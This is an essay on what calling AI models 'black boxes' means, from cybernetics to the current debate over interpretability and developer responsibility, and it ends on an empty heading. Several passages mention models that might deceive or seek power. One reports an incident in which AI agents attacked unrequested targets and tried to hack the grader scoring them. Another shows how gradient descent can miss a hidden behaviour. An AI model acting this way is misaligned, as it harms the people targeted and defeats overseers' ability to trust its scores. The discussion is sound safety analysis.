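# What "black box" means for AI models, and who is responsible for their opacity

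## What a black box is and what is hidden in a trained model

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by what goes in and what comes out. Engineers have used the phrase for sealed equipment, and psychologists have used it for the brain. People now often use it for artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition.

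With AI models the phrase has spread beyond that definition. People call a model a black box when a company keeps it on its own servers and customers see only its answers. They also use the phrase when anyone can download every number in the model from a public website, because they don't understand the numbers. The difference affects who has to answer for the harm that AI systems do. Outsiders can blame a company for withholding its model, but if nobody understands a model, it may seem that nobody is responsible for its opacity.

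### From radar sets to cybernetics

The term "black box" originally referred to electronic devices in black metal housings, according to *black box* (2020), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins. A 1932 magazine article used "little black box" for a set of keys, laid out like a typewriter's, with which an operator on a destroyer steered the crewless target ship USS Utah. In 1943 a newspaper used the phrase for the device that aimed the guns of the B-17 bomber. The people who worked with such equipment seldom knew how it worked inside, and after the war the phrase came to mean any system that could be described without knowing its inner workings. R. M. Ryder and R. J. Kircher treated the transistor this way in the Bell System Technical Journal in 1949. They reasoned that an engineer can design a circuit without knowing transistor physics, because anything with the same electrical behaviour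 at its terminals would act the same. The flight recorder is called a black box because people already used the term for any boxed electronic device. It is nearly the opposite of the kind of black box discussed here, since investigators open it to find out what happened.

Radar work during the war made the idea into a method. *Pragmatism at War* (Galison, 2001) describes how American physicists had to design components for very short radio waves. Ordinary wires and capacitors were about as long as the waves and acted as antennae, so the physicists used hollow copper shapes instead and planned to calculate the electric and magnetic fields inside them completely. The shapes were too complicated for that, and the engineers kept changing them. Radio engineers already had a simpler method. They replaced a loudspeaker on paper with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation of input to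 output, and ignored how the cardboard inside it vibrated. The physicists slowly and, by Galison's account, painfully learned to do the same.

The concept passed from engineers to cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in machines and living things. Petrick (2020) recounts in *Building the Black Box* that cyberneticians used it in the 1950s and 1960s as both a metaphor and a working model. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his example, an engineer has a sealed box with terminals for input and output, and must deduce what he can about its contents. Ashby knew of a literal case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had malfunctioned and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

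Ashby argued that whatever anyone can learn from a black box with given inputs and outputs comes from rearranging a timed list of its input and output states, which he called the protocol. To avoid assumptions about the box, he imagined one that had fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. He pushes a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. He accidentally presses another button, and the box grows 20 degrees warmer. He writes all this down with the times, and that record is his only evidence.

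He showed the rearranging on a small case with two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. From a record of seventeen moments he drew up a table of which output follows which under each input. The table is perfectly regular, so the box behaves like a machine, and an observer can predict it as far as the record goes. One cell is empty because the output g appeared only once, at the start, under α. Nothing in the record leads back to g, so nobody can say what β would have done there.

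A fuller record of inputs and outputs would still not determine what is inside the box. Ashby cited a result of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. The philosopher Mario Bunge, who worked out a general theory of black boxes in 1963, made a similar point. He noted that inferring the kind of system from its inputs and outputs usually has many answers, while finding a known system's output from a known input usually has one.

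Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, contrasted the black box with a "white box" in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He defined a black box as apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, although we need not know the structure that performs it. In a white box, the builders have put in the relation between input and output themselves, following a structural plan for a result they fixed beforehand. (In computer security, "white box" has a weaker sense, meaning a system whose internals the tester can see.) Wiener also described a way to copy a black box into a white one. One feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown circuit and a bank of known circuits, compares the outputs, and uses feedback to adjust the strength of each known circuit. The bank then becomes a working equivalent of the unknown circuit, though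 the structure inside "may be vastly different".

All these writers treat the box as something an observer faces from outside. The sociologist Bruno Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, was interested in how people stop looking inside it. He follows a researcher named Whittaker, who writes programs to compare long stretches of DNA. Much about the project is unsettled, but Whittaker takes the double helix and his Data General computer for granted. Watson and Crick won a Nobel Prize for the double helix after a fierce contest, and it has become a premise buried in thousands of lines of Whittaker's code. The computer had also taken great labour to build. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour described technical work as "made invisible by its own success": when a machine runs well, its users attend only to inputs and outputs, even if nothing prevents them from looking inside.

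### What people choose and what training sets

A neural network does a lot of simple arithmetic, organized in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The weights, which here include the constants, determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

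A training program, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. They start out more or less random, and the program changes them step by step. At each step, it runs an example through the network and uses a formula to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and how steeply, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies the input. If w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3, then the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2, or −8, so a slightly larger w would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 8, or 0.4, and w becomes 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. Training a large model repeats this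 kind of step for many billions of weights at once, over a huge number of examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly passages of text, and the main objective in the early stages is to give a high probability to the word or fragment that comes next.

People make many of the decisions in this process. The developer, the organisation that builds and trains the model, chooses the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, the objective that defines error, the step size and when to stop training. It also decides which tests the model must pass before release. The deployer, who may be someone else, decides which people or tasks to use the model on. Developers and deployers can record all of these choices and give their reasons for them. But they can't give such a reason for the value of a particular weight, except that the training procedure produced it.

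Wiener described a checkers program that A. L. Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. It rated each possible move by a weighted handful of considerations, such as the number of pieces on both sides and their mobility. At intervals it recalculated the weightings from games won and lost, and after ten to twenty hours it could beat Samuel. Training set the weightings, but a person had named every quantity they multiplied, so anyone could see how much weight mobility had. In a modern network, training also determines the quantities in the middle layers. These have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one represents.

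A trained network therefore falls somewhere between Wiener's black box and white box. Its developer has complete information about its structure, including the exact value of every parameter, whereas the structure of a black box may be unknown. But nobody built in the relation between input and output according to a plan, as they would with a white box.

### Two networks that give the same answers

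How much can a person learn from outputs, and how much from weights? Two very small networks, A and B, give an exact answer for one case. Each takes two numbers, x and y, and has two units in the middle:

A(x, y) = relu(x + y) − 2 · relu(x + y − 1)

B(x, y) = relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)

Here 1 means "on" and 0 means "off". The task is to output 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the value of each middle unit and the outputs for the four on/off input combinations, then for one combination halfway between them.

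| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | Output of A | relu(x − y) | relu(y − x) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer on all four on/off inputs, so a tester who had only those results could not tell them apart. But A adds the inputs, while B compares them. A's first unit holds the total of the inputs, its second holds the amount by which the total exceeds one, and its output is the total minus twice that excess. One of B's units is positive when x is larger and the other when y is larger, so its output is the distance between the two inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the total is 1 and the distance is 0, so A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

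If the four on/off inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, a little algebra shows that A and B agree along all four edges and disagree at every point inside, most widely at the centre. More testing therefore helps only if it includes points inside the square. A tester who held one input at 0 or 1 and varied the other as finely as she liked would never see a difference. Infinitely many other networks also pass the original test, because t times A plus (1 − t) times B passes it for any number t. Shannon's point about relays therefore also applies to relu units.

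The weights are enough to work out how each network operates, but only after some analysis. Network A consists of eight numbers: four weights into the middle units (1, 1, 1, 1), two constants (0, −1) and two weights into the output (1, −2). In the same order, network B's numbers are 1, −1, −1, 1, then 0, 0, then 1, 1. These lists are complete, so anyone who has them can calculate the output for any input. But a person still has to derive from the numbers that A adds and B compares. Knowing this lets someone foresee trouble at the centre of the square without trying every point. It is a description of the mechanism, meaning the internal steps from input to output, in terms a person can use.

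The derivation takes a minute with eight numbers, but with many billions it requires a whole field, interpretability research, which aims to describe mechanisms in terms that people can understand and test. The gap between complete data and a usable description is older than neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

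### Three meanings of the label

Someone who calls an AI model a black box may lack access, meaning the ability to inspect or run the model's code, weights, data or records. The engineer with the sealed bomb-sight lacked access, as does a customer who can only send questions to a company's server. The obstacle is a casing, a contract or a law, and whoever controls it could remove it, though that would not necessarily let anyone understand what is inside.

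A speaker who calls a model a black box may also mean that nobody can describe its mechanism, even with access to the weights. Disclosure by the developer changes little in this case, because the developer doesn't have the description either, and only research could supply it. Either problem can occur without the other. A lender might keep secret a six-term scoring formula that its staff fully understand, and a model's weights may be free to download even though nobody can explain how the model works.

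The remaining use of "black box" is not a complaint. The radio engineer who ignored the cardboard in the loudspeaker, and Latour's researcher with his computer, could have looked inside but had no reason to. Ashby thought this was normal in everyday life. Even a bicycle is a black box, he wrote, because nobody sees the forces between atoms that join pedal to wheel, and a child learns to ride without knowing about them. He gave researchers similar advice about large systems. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know whether it will contract to a ball or spread into a disc, and has little use for volumes of tables giving each star's path. Whether it is safe to ignore the inside therefore depends on the question being asked and on whether the device keeps working.

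Arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between these uses of "black box". A developer may understand a model that customers aren't allowed to see, and looking inside a model might reveal something even if users get by without doing so.

### Opacity depends on who is asking

Humphreys gave the most widely used definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to follow in practice.

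Under this definition, a system is opaque only to a particular observer at a particular time. Network A is opaque to the tester when she has only four results, but not once she has read the eight numbers and done the algebra. Ashby described a similar case. Two observers study a machine, but only one of them can see a part of it called Z. The one who sees Z can predict the machine from its present state and reports that it has no memory. The other can predict it just as well, but only by keeping track of earlier inputs, and insists that it has memory. Ashby did not take sides, because the two were describing different systems.

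Whether a model is opaque depends on which details count as "relevant". Humphreys allowed that this varies between people. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count. If every multiplication inside a large neural network is relevant, then the network is essentially opaque to all humans, but so is an ordinary weather simulation. If a shorter description would be enough, we can't tell whether the network is essentially opaque until researchers have looked for one. Relevance also depends on purpose. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know what would have changed the decision, while an engineer repairing the model wants to know which part produced the error. It is therefore most useful to think of opacity as a person's lack of the knowledge relevant to their purpose.

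Humphreys presented this inaccessibility as something theoretical science had not met before the 1940s. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) disputes this, arguing that people have long recognised processes whose beginning and end they could observe but whose middle they could not, including much of what happens in their own brains. It adds that for centuries "sympathy" was the name for hidden mechanisms in nature and the mind. This seems right as a point about observers, but computers are a less familiar case because people built the opaque process and could in principle print out every step.

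In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) separated three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people or things, such as spam filters, credit card fraud detection, search engines, credit scoring, and decisions on loans and insurance. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is that most people lack the training to read code. The third is the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog Digressions & Impressions, notes that Burrell never defines opacity itself, though the kind that comes from machine learning is a variant of Humphreys's.

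*What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses the reasons for opacity and possible remedies. Organisations usually defend secrecy on the grounds that the method is a trade secret, as with Google's ranking of search results, or that people who knew it could game it. The second argument also applies to governments looking for tax fraud. People create this opacity, so they can undo it, or at least let auditors inspect the method on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines. The remedy for people's lack of technical training is teaching, and perhaps journalists who can explain the methods. Neither remedy removes the opacity of machine learning, where a model may draw on "billions or trillions of data examples" and thousands of properties of each. The post adds that opacity can also arise without machine learning, because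 large teams often patch together old code and connect it to other systems until even experts struggle to trace what the whole is doing.

One system can be opaque in all these ways at once. A mail provider keeps its spam filter secret so that spammers cannot write messages that evade it. Most users could not read the filter's code if they had it, and the provider's own engineers may not know why the trained filter caught a particular message. Because each of these groups lacks something different, publishing the code would help only some of them. An organisation can also be transparent, in the sense of disclosing what it knows, by releasing its tests, error rates and design decisions, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

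Three further terms concern the people around the model. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility is the connection between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame fair. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, with or without fault depending on the law. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a loan because of a score from a model it bought. A regulator can hold the bank accountable by demanding that it justify its use of the model without testing. The applicant may hold the manager who ignored earlier complaints morally responsible. Whether anyone is liable to the applicant depends on local law. Some philosophers think a machine can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, and they call such cases responsibility gaps.

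## The view that nobody understands what training produces

Some people think AI models are black boxes even to the engineers who trained them. They accept that the developer has every weight, but they say the training procedure people chose produced a program whose workings nobody can yet explain. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "standard opacity". Unlike shallower kinds of opacity, which affect only users or the people a system makes decisions about, it also affects experts.

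*Do we understand how neural networks work?*, by SE Gyges, argues that people understand the arithmetic a network performs, its training objective, and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of its weights, because someone had to write all of these as code. They don't deeply understand the network that results. Gyges once asked Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter. Claude wrote one because Gyges asked, and it could do so because its training text included poems and writing about bees. But Gyges can't say what inside the network produced the poem, and nobody could have worked out the poem by reading the training code. Engineers usually reverse-engineer a product because somebody else made it and won't explain it. They have to reverse-engineer their own neural networks because gradient descent set the details and, as Gyges puts it, "no person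 did it".

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises the philosopher Creel's distinction between three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a given occasion, with its hardware and data. A developer with good records can know nearly everything about the code and the run, but lacks an account of how the trained model functions as a whole.

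### Amodei on an ignorance without precedent

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that outsiders are right to worry when they learn how little developers understand their models, and called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but when a generative model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

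Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A developer's choices guide a model loosely, as a gardener's choices guide a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape and would struggle to explain it afterwards.

The plant comparison also shows why "unprecedented" is too strong. People bred crops for thousands of years without knowing how the plants worked, and Gyges points out that nobody fully understands how many medicines act at the molecular level. Crooked Timber adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. His claim is more convincing if he means unprecedented in software, where people were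 used to someone having written whatever a program did.

Many of the dangers Amodei describes arise because developers can't rule out harmful behavior in a model. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, although nobody intended it. Testers can question the model and watch what it does, but Amodei compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Developers also try to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, but they can find the tricks that defeat their safeguards only by trying them. Opacity causes more ordinary problems too. Lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, and biologists learn little biology from a model's accurate predictions about proteins. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether a model has welfare that matters morally, because training could accidentally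 produce a model that appears fine when it isn't.

Not understanding what training produces also makes the dangers hard to prove. In 2025 Amodei thought there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, and that a "smoking gun" would most likely come from interpretability research. Some of the evidence he now finds most worrying came from models' behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. People could tell that something had gone badly wrong without examining the models' weights, but only after the agents had acted.

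In his 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that within five to ten years it would become something like an MRI scan for AI, reliable even on very advanced models. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates such models might come years before the full scan. He considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering, which seeks a complete account of how a model works, to more practical goals.

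### The comparison with an encrypted computation

Thane Ruthenis, in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, defends the phrase "black box" against people who object that models are open to inspection. Ruthenis grants that researchers know the architectures and a good deal about training, but says they don't know which algorithms a trained model carries out when it turns an input into an output. On this view, models are black boxes "relative to us", and by default we learn little more from looking inside one than from watching a homomorphically encrypted computation without the key.

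Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone with complete access to the process could copy down every operation and intermediate value and still not know whether the computer was adding up salaries or analysing a blood test.

Ruthenis concedes that a model isn't a black box relative to the training algorithm, which can access and adjust every computation, but finds this use of the term counterintuitive. There is good reason to set that use aside, because gradient descent uses the slope of the error for each weight, and the procedure contains no description of what the network does. The algorithm can therefore use every weight without anybody understanding them.

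The encryption comparison describes access well but makes the prospects for understanding a network look too bleak. Cryptographers design their methods so that studying the operations won't reveal the contents, whereas nobody designs a network to resist study. Its weights are hard to read because, as Amodei says, training doesn't optimise them to be legible. A little algebra on eight numbers showed that network A adds its inputs and network B compares them, but it would have revealed nothing if the networks had been well encrypted. Ruthenis's other comparison, with watching a human brain through neuroimaging, is closer, since neuroscientists do learn things that way, slowly and incompletely.

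Readers of the post questioned how much the ignorance matters. One noted that engineers can't follow the details of rocket exhaust either, but can control it by changing the rocket. Developers can likewise steer a language model through its training data, and the reader predicted that all the models that are good at chess will turn out to have had plenty of chess in theirs. Another reader responded to a comparison with medicines and plant varieties by saying that their dangers are easier to contain, because a drug harms only people who take it and a new plant won't resist control in unfamiliar ways. Ruthenis replied that many people feel safe about AI partly because they assume somebody understands it, so correcting the assumption should change how safe they feel. That seems right, although it doesn't establish how much less safe they should feel.

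### How a network learns and what it learns

"We don't understand it" can be a complaint about the training or about the result. The philosopher Boge distinguishes h-opacity from w-opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder describe as opacity about *how* a deep network learns and about *what* it learns, respectively.

An example from particle physics shows why the second matters. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained networks to pick out signs of new particles in simulated collisions. They gave one network only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each track, and withheld the quantities that physicists normally calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. The network still did better than other methods, and adding the calculated quantities improved it only modestly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the network had found the information in those quantities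 by itself.

Chang and colleagues (2018) then showed how to investigate what a network has learned without studying its training. They removed all information about one chosen quantity from simulated collision data and measured how far performance fell. For one kind of hypothetical particle, the network could no longer tell signal from background once they removed the mass. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. The method worked because physicists already had names for both quantities. Boge worries more about real discoveries, where a network may depend on something for which nobody yet has a concept.

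Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, focus on training. They use "prediction opacity" to mean not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" to mean not understanding how the weights change during training and the effects that appear along the way. One such effect is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. A network's designers may not understand the learning process even though they have full access to it, so Stein and Raidl conclude that lack of access can't be the cause of learning opacity.

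### Three sources of opacity in training

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a state that changes over time according to a rule. The state is the full set of weights, the rule is the update algorithm, and the training data are the environment. They check training for three properties that make natural systems such as weather and ecosystems hard to understand.

**Sensitivity to starting weights.** A ball placed on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on a tiny difference in position. Stein and Raidl also give a numerical example, the logistic map, which biologists use to model how one generation's population affects the next:

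xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.530, while a starting value of 0.52 gives about 0.996.

In neural networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the rule for drawing them at random. Under a poor rule, many units start out "saturated", meaning their output hardly responds to their input. The size of a weight's update depends on that response, so the weights of saturated units barely change. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that for one common type of unit, the choice of starting rule changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. He et al. (2015) trained the same network under two rules that differed in a single parameter, and training settled on a solution under only one of them.

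This kind of sensitivity limits weather forecasters because they can't measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas a developer knows the exact starting weights and update rule. Stein and Raidl therefore claim only that sensitivity limits "pragmatic understanding", the ability to control the main consequences of a set-up and to foresee them without doing the full calculation. Choosing a starting rule is often guesswork, but saturation explains why some rules fail, so in their own example researchers gain some of the understanding that Stein and Raidl say is missing.

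In gradient descent, the slope of the error for a weight decides how far that weight moves. That slope depends on all the other weights, which are changing at the same time. The earlier example had input 2, desired output 3 and w = 0.5. If we add a second weight, v = 1, the output becomes v × w × 2. The slope for w is still −8, and the slope for v is −4. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 0.9 and v becomes 1.2. The next step adds about 0.20 to w, but it would have added 0.24 if v had stayed at 1. In a large network, billions of weights affect one another in this way.

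Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve. Without one, researchers run experiments and generalise from the results. Herrmann and colleagues (2024), whom Stein and Raidl cite, found that such experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers want, that researchers often use poorly defined concepts and overstate the reliability of statistical tests, and that some findings don't replicate. Better research practice could remove many of these serious obstacles to understanding, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

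**Sensitivity to training data.** A network must respond to its data to learn anything, but it can also be sensitive to the order of the examples and to tiny changes in them. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its performance on new images depended on whether they started with the easier shapes and when they switched to the harder ones. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image too slightly for a person to see, and the retrained model reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

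### Whether opaque training means an opaque model

Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are fundamental to how neural networks learn, so removing them would change the learning itself. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless models are built to be interpretable from the outset.

Their evidence suggests that people can predict training only to a limited extent, but it doesn't show that they can't understand the finished model. A person can work out that network A adds its inputs without knowing where its eight numbers came from. Likewise, an anatomist can explain how a heart pumps without being able to predict how an embryo will grow one. The philosopher Søgaard, who also separates opacity about training from opacity about a trained network's answers, makes the point with a thought experiment. A program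 that draws weights at random could, by an enormous fluke, produce an exact copy of a trained network. The copy would be just as hard to understand as the original, even though it was never trained.

Conversely, a developer could save every update made during training and still have no usable description of the resulting network. Stein and Raidl say that a better understanding of learning would most likely help with prediction opacity, because training produces the network that makes the predictions. This is plausible, but it implies only that understanding training would be helpful, not that it is necessary.

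Even when people can't predict a particular value in a sensitive process, they may still understand the process. Of the two logistic-map sequences, the one from 0.52 is nearly the same as the one from 0.51 but runs one generation ahead, though they look unrelated if one compares only their tenth values. The ninth value of the sequence from 0.52 is about 0.533, close to the other's tenth. Both starting points are just above 0.5, and the next value falls short of 1 by four times the square of the distance from 0.5, so doubling that distance makes the shortfall four times as large. While the values are small, each generation also multiplies them by about four, so starting twice as far from 0.5 puts a sequence about one generation ahead. Stein and Raidl think that coarser descriptions of this sort are a promising route for machine learning. Ecologists, for example, can write a formula for the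 sizes of predator and prey populations, though not for each predator's hunts.

Gyges has a more direct argument for a permanent limit, because it concerns the trained model itself. If a system is fully optimised, with nothing wasted, no correct explanation of what it does could be shorter than the system, so a very large system would be impossible to understand. This might be true of an explanation that has to reproduce every output. But people usually want to know something narrower, such as whether a model will deceive its users, and an answer to that can leave out most of what the model does. Researchers will have to investigate whether short, reliable answers exist for the questions that matter most.

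Learning opacity matters when the question is about how a model was trained. A court or regulator might want to know which training examples caused a model to treat some applicants worse than others. Søgaard notes that two copies of a network trained on the same data in different orders will be influenced by different examples. A developer who kept no record of the order might therefore be unable to answer the question from the finished weights alone.

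### What follows for developers

Amodei and Ruthenis both treat this ignorance as a reason to demand more of developers. Ruthenis expects the public to be much more concerned once people realise that nobody can vouch for a model by explaining how it works, and wants campaigners to use that concern to win support for regulation. One reader thought the slogan was exaggerated, since "about as unpredictable as weather" is very different from "we have no idea how the AI works".

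Amodei's demands have become stricter. In 2025 he opposed a legal requirement to scan models, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that governments have the power to block a release. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. Drugs are the most useful comparison here, because companies sell them without fully knowing how they work, and regulators respond by requiring trials. Pointing out that medicines are opaque too therefore does little to weaken the case for duties on AI developers.

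In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on "choices made by the people who build it", rather than amounting to a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, "how well we can look inside it", and whether developers hold it back when something seems wrong. On this account, developers are partly responsible for the ignorance about their models, since they decide how much to spend on reducing it and whether to release a model in the meantime.

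Critics suspect that such admissions also serve the companies. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) makes the narrower objection that interpretability research done inside a company produces knowledge that stays there. Amodei has partly addressed this objection. He concedes that Anthropic chooses what to include in its risk reports, and he has committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. According to Ball, they can publish their findings without giving Anthropic editorial control.

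## The view that a model is open because its weights can be read

Some researchers think a model is not a black box to anyone who has its weights. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research, Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued that neural networks, unlike brains, are white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". She gave this as a reason for optimism about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

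A developer can read every weight in a neural network, change any of them and run the network again. Belrose wrote that people can analyse and manipulate such programs however they want "at essentially no cost". By contrast, people can observe only a small fraction of what the roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in a human brain do. Scanners and scalp electrodes detect coarse traces such as blood flow, while electrodes inserted into the brain reach only a few cells. Parents therefore have to shape children with role models, rewards and punishments, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they intended.

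She was using "white box" in the computer security sense rather than Wiener's.

### What the weights let people do

Anyone with the weights can calculate gradients, the lists of slopes that training uses. Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network, using about as much computation as running the model a few times. It can also find the slope for every input, which shows how to alter an input to change the answer. Someone who can only send queries has to estimate those slopes, most simply by nudging one input at a time. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so this method takes 150,529 queries, one for the original picture and one for each nudge.

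People with full access can also record a model's activations, the values its units produce while it handles an input, and change some of them before the model finishes. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, did both with a small version of Llama, a model whose weights are public. The model had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

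The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes and applauds the demonstration, but points out that it took great ingenuity and months of research to make a repair that would have been trivial in a five-line program. Access to the model made the repair possible, but the researchers also needed to know roughly what the activations stood for.

### Whether access makes analysis cheap

A reader of Belrose's essay objected to the words "at essentially no cost" with an analogy. If you walk past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money, you could in a sense take the money for nothing, but you won't, because you don't know it is there. The reader compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Being able to view such a program is helpful, but people who study trained models spend months on a single project.

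Belrose replied that the easy operation she had in mind was gradient descent, which she thought was sufficient for good-enough alignment. She called her own interpretability work a bonus. Her critic then asked what a software engineer would call a terabyte of compiled code, the machine-readable form of a program, and predicted that most would say "closer to black box". Belrose objected that changing what compiled code does requires laborious analysis, whereas a developer can fine-tune a network, meaning train it further on new examples, without first working out how it operates.

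That is a real advantage, but it concerns how easily people can change a model. A system can be easy to control but hard to understand, or easy to understand but hard to control. The critic pointed out that a sealed box is still a black box even if it has many knobs on the outside that alter its behaviour. Anyone can understand a simple thermostat after a thirty-second explanation, even if its dial is broken and it can't be adjusted.

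### What gradient descent can miss

Belrose made a stronger claim about control, writing that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation includes all of an AI's "thoughts". She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would detect the plan and almost surely make it less likely.

The calculation does include every weight, but it measures only how each weight affects the error on the training examples. Suppose a network computes

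f(x) = w · x + c · relu(x − 10)

and every training example has x between 0 and 1. The second term is always 0, so the slope for c is 0 as well, and plain gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. If that value is 50, an input of 12 adds 100 to the output. Training included c at every step and never corrected it, although a person who read the formula would spot the problem at once.

Belrose also argued that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that murder plots don't help a model earn good ratings from people. This is possible in the example, since developers often add a penalty for large weights, which would shrink c towards 0. But her conclusion then depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simplicity in large models, which access to the weights doesn't settle. The argument also fails where bad behaviour improves the score. If an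 agent successfully hacks the grader that scores its work, as the agents in the incident Amodei described tried to do, gradient descent will reinforce the hacking.

Belrose also drew evidence from animals. An innate reward system changes an animal's neural circuits directly, using simple rules, and in humans it reliably produces empathy for friends, parental instinct and a desire for revenge. The reward signals are simple enough to fit in the genome, so she concluded that similarly simple ones could align AI at or above human level. This is good evidence that a process can instil motives without anybody understanding the brain, but weaker evidence that the motives will be the ones people want. The human reward system also produces a desire for revenge, and, as Belrose says, many people are selfish when they can get away with it.

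### Knowing every number

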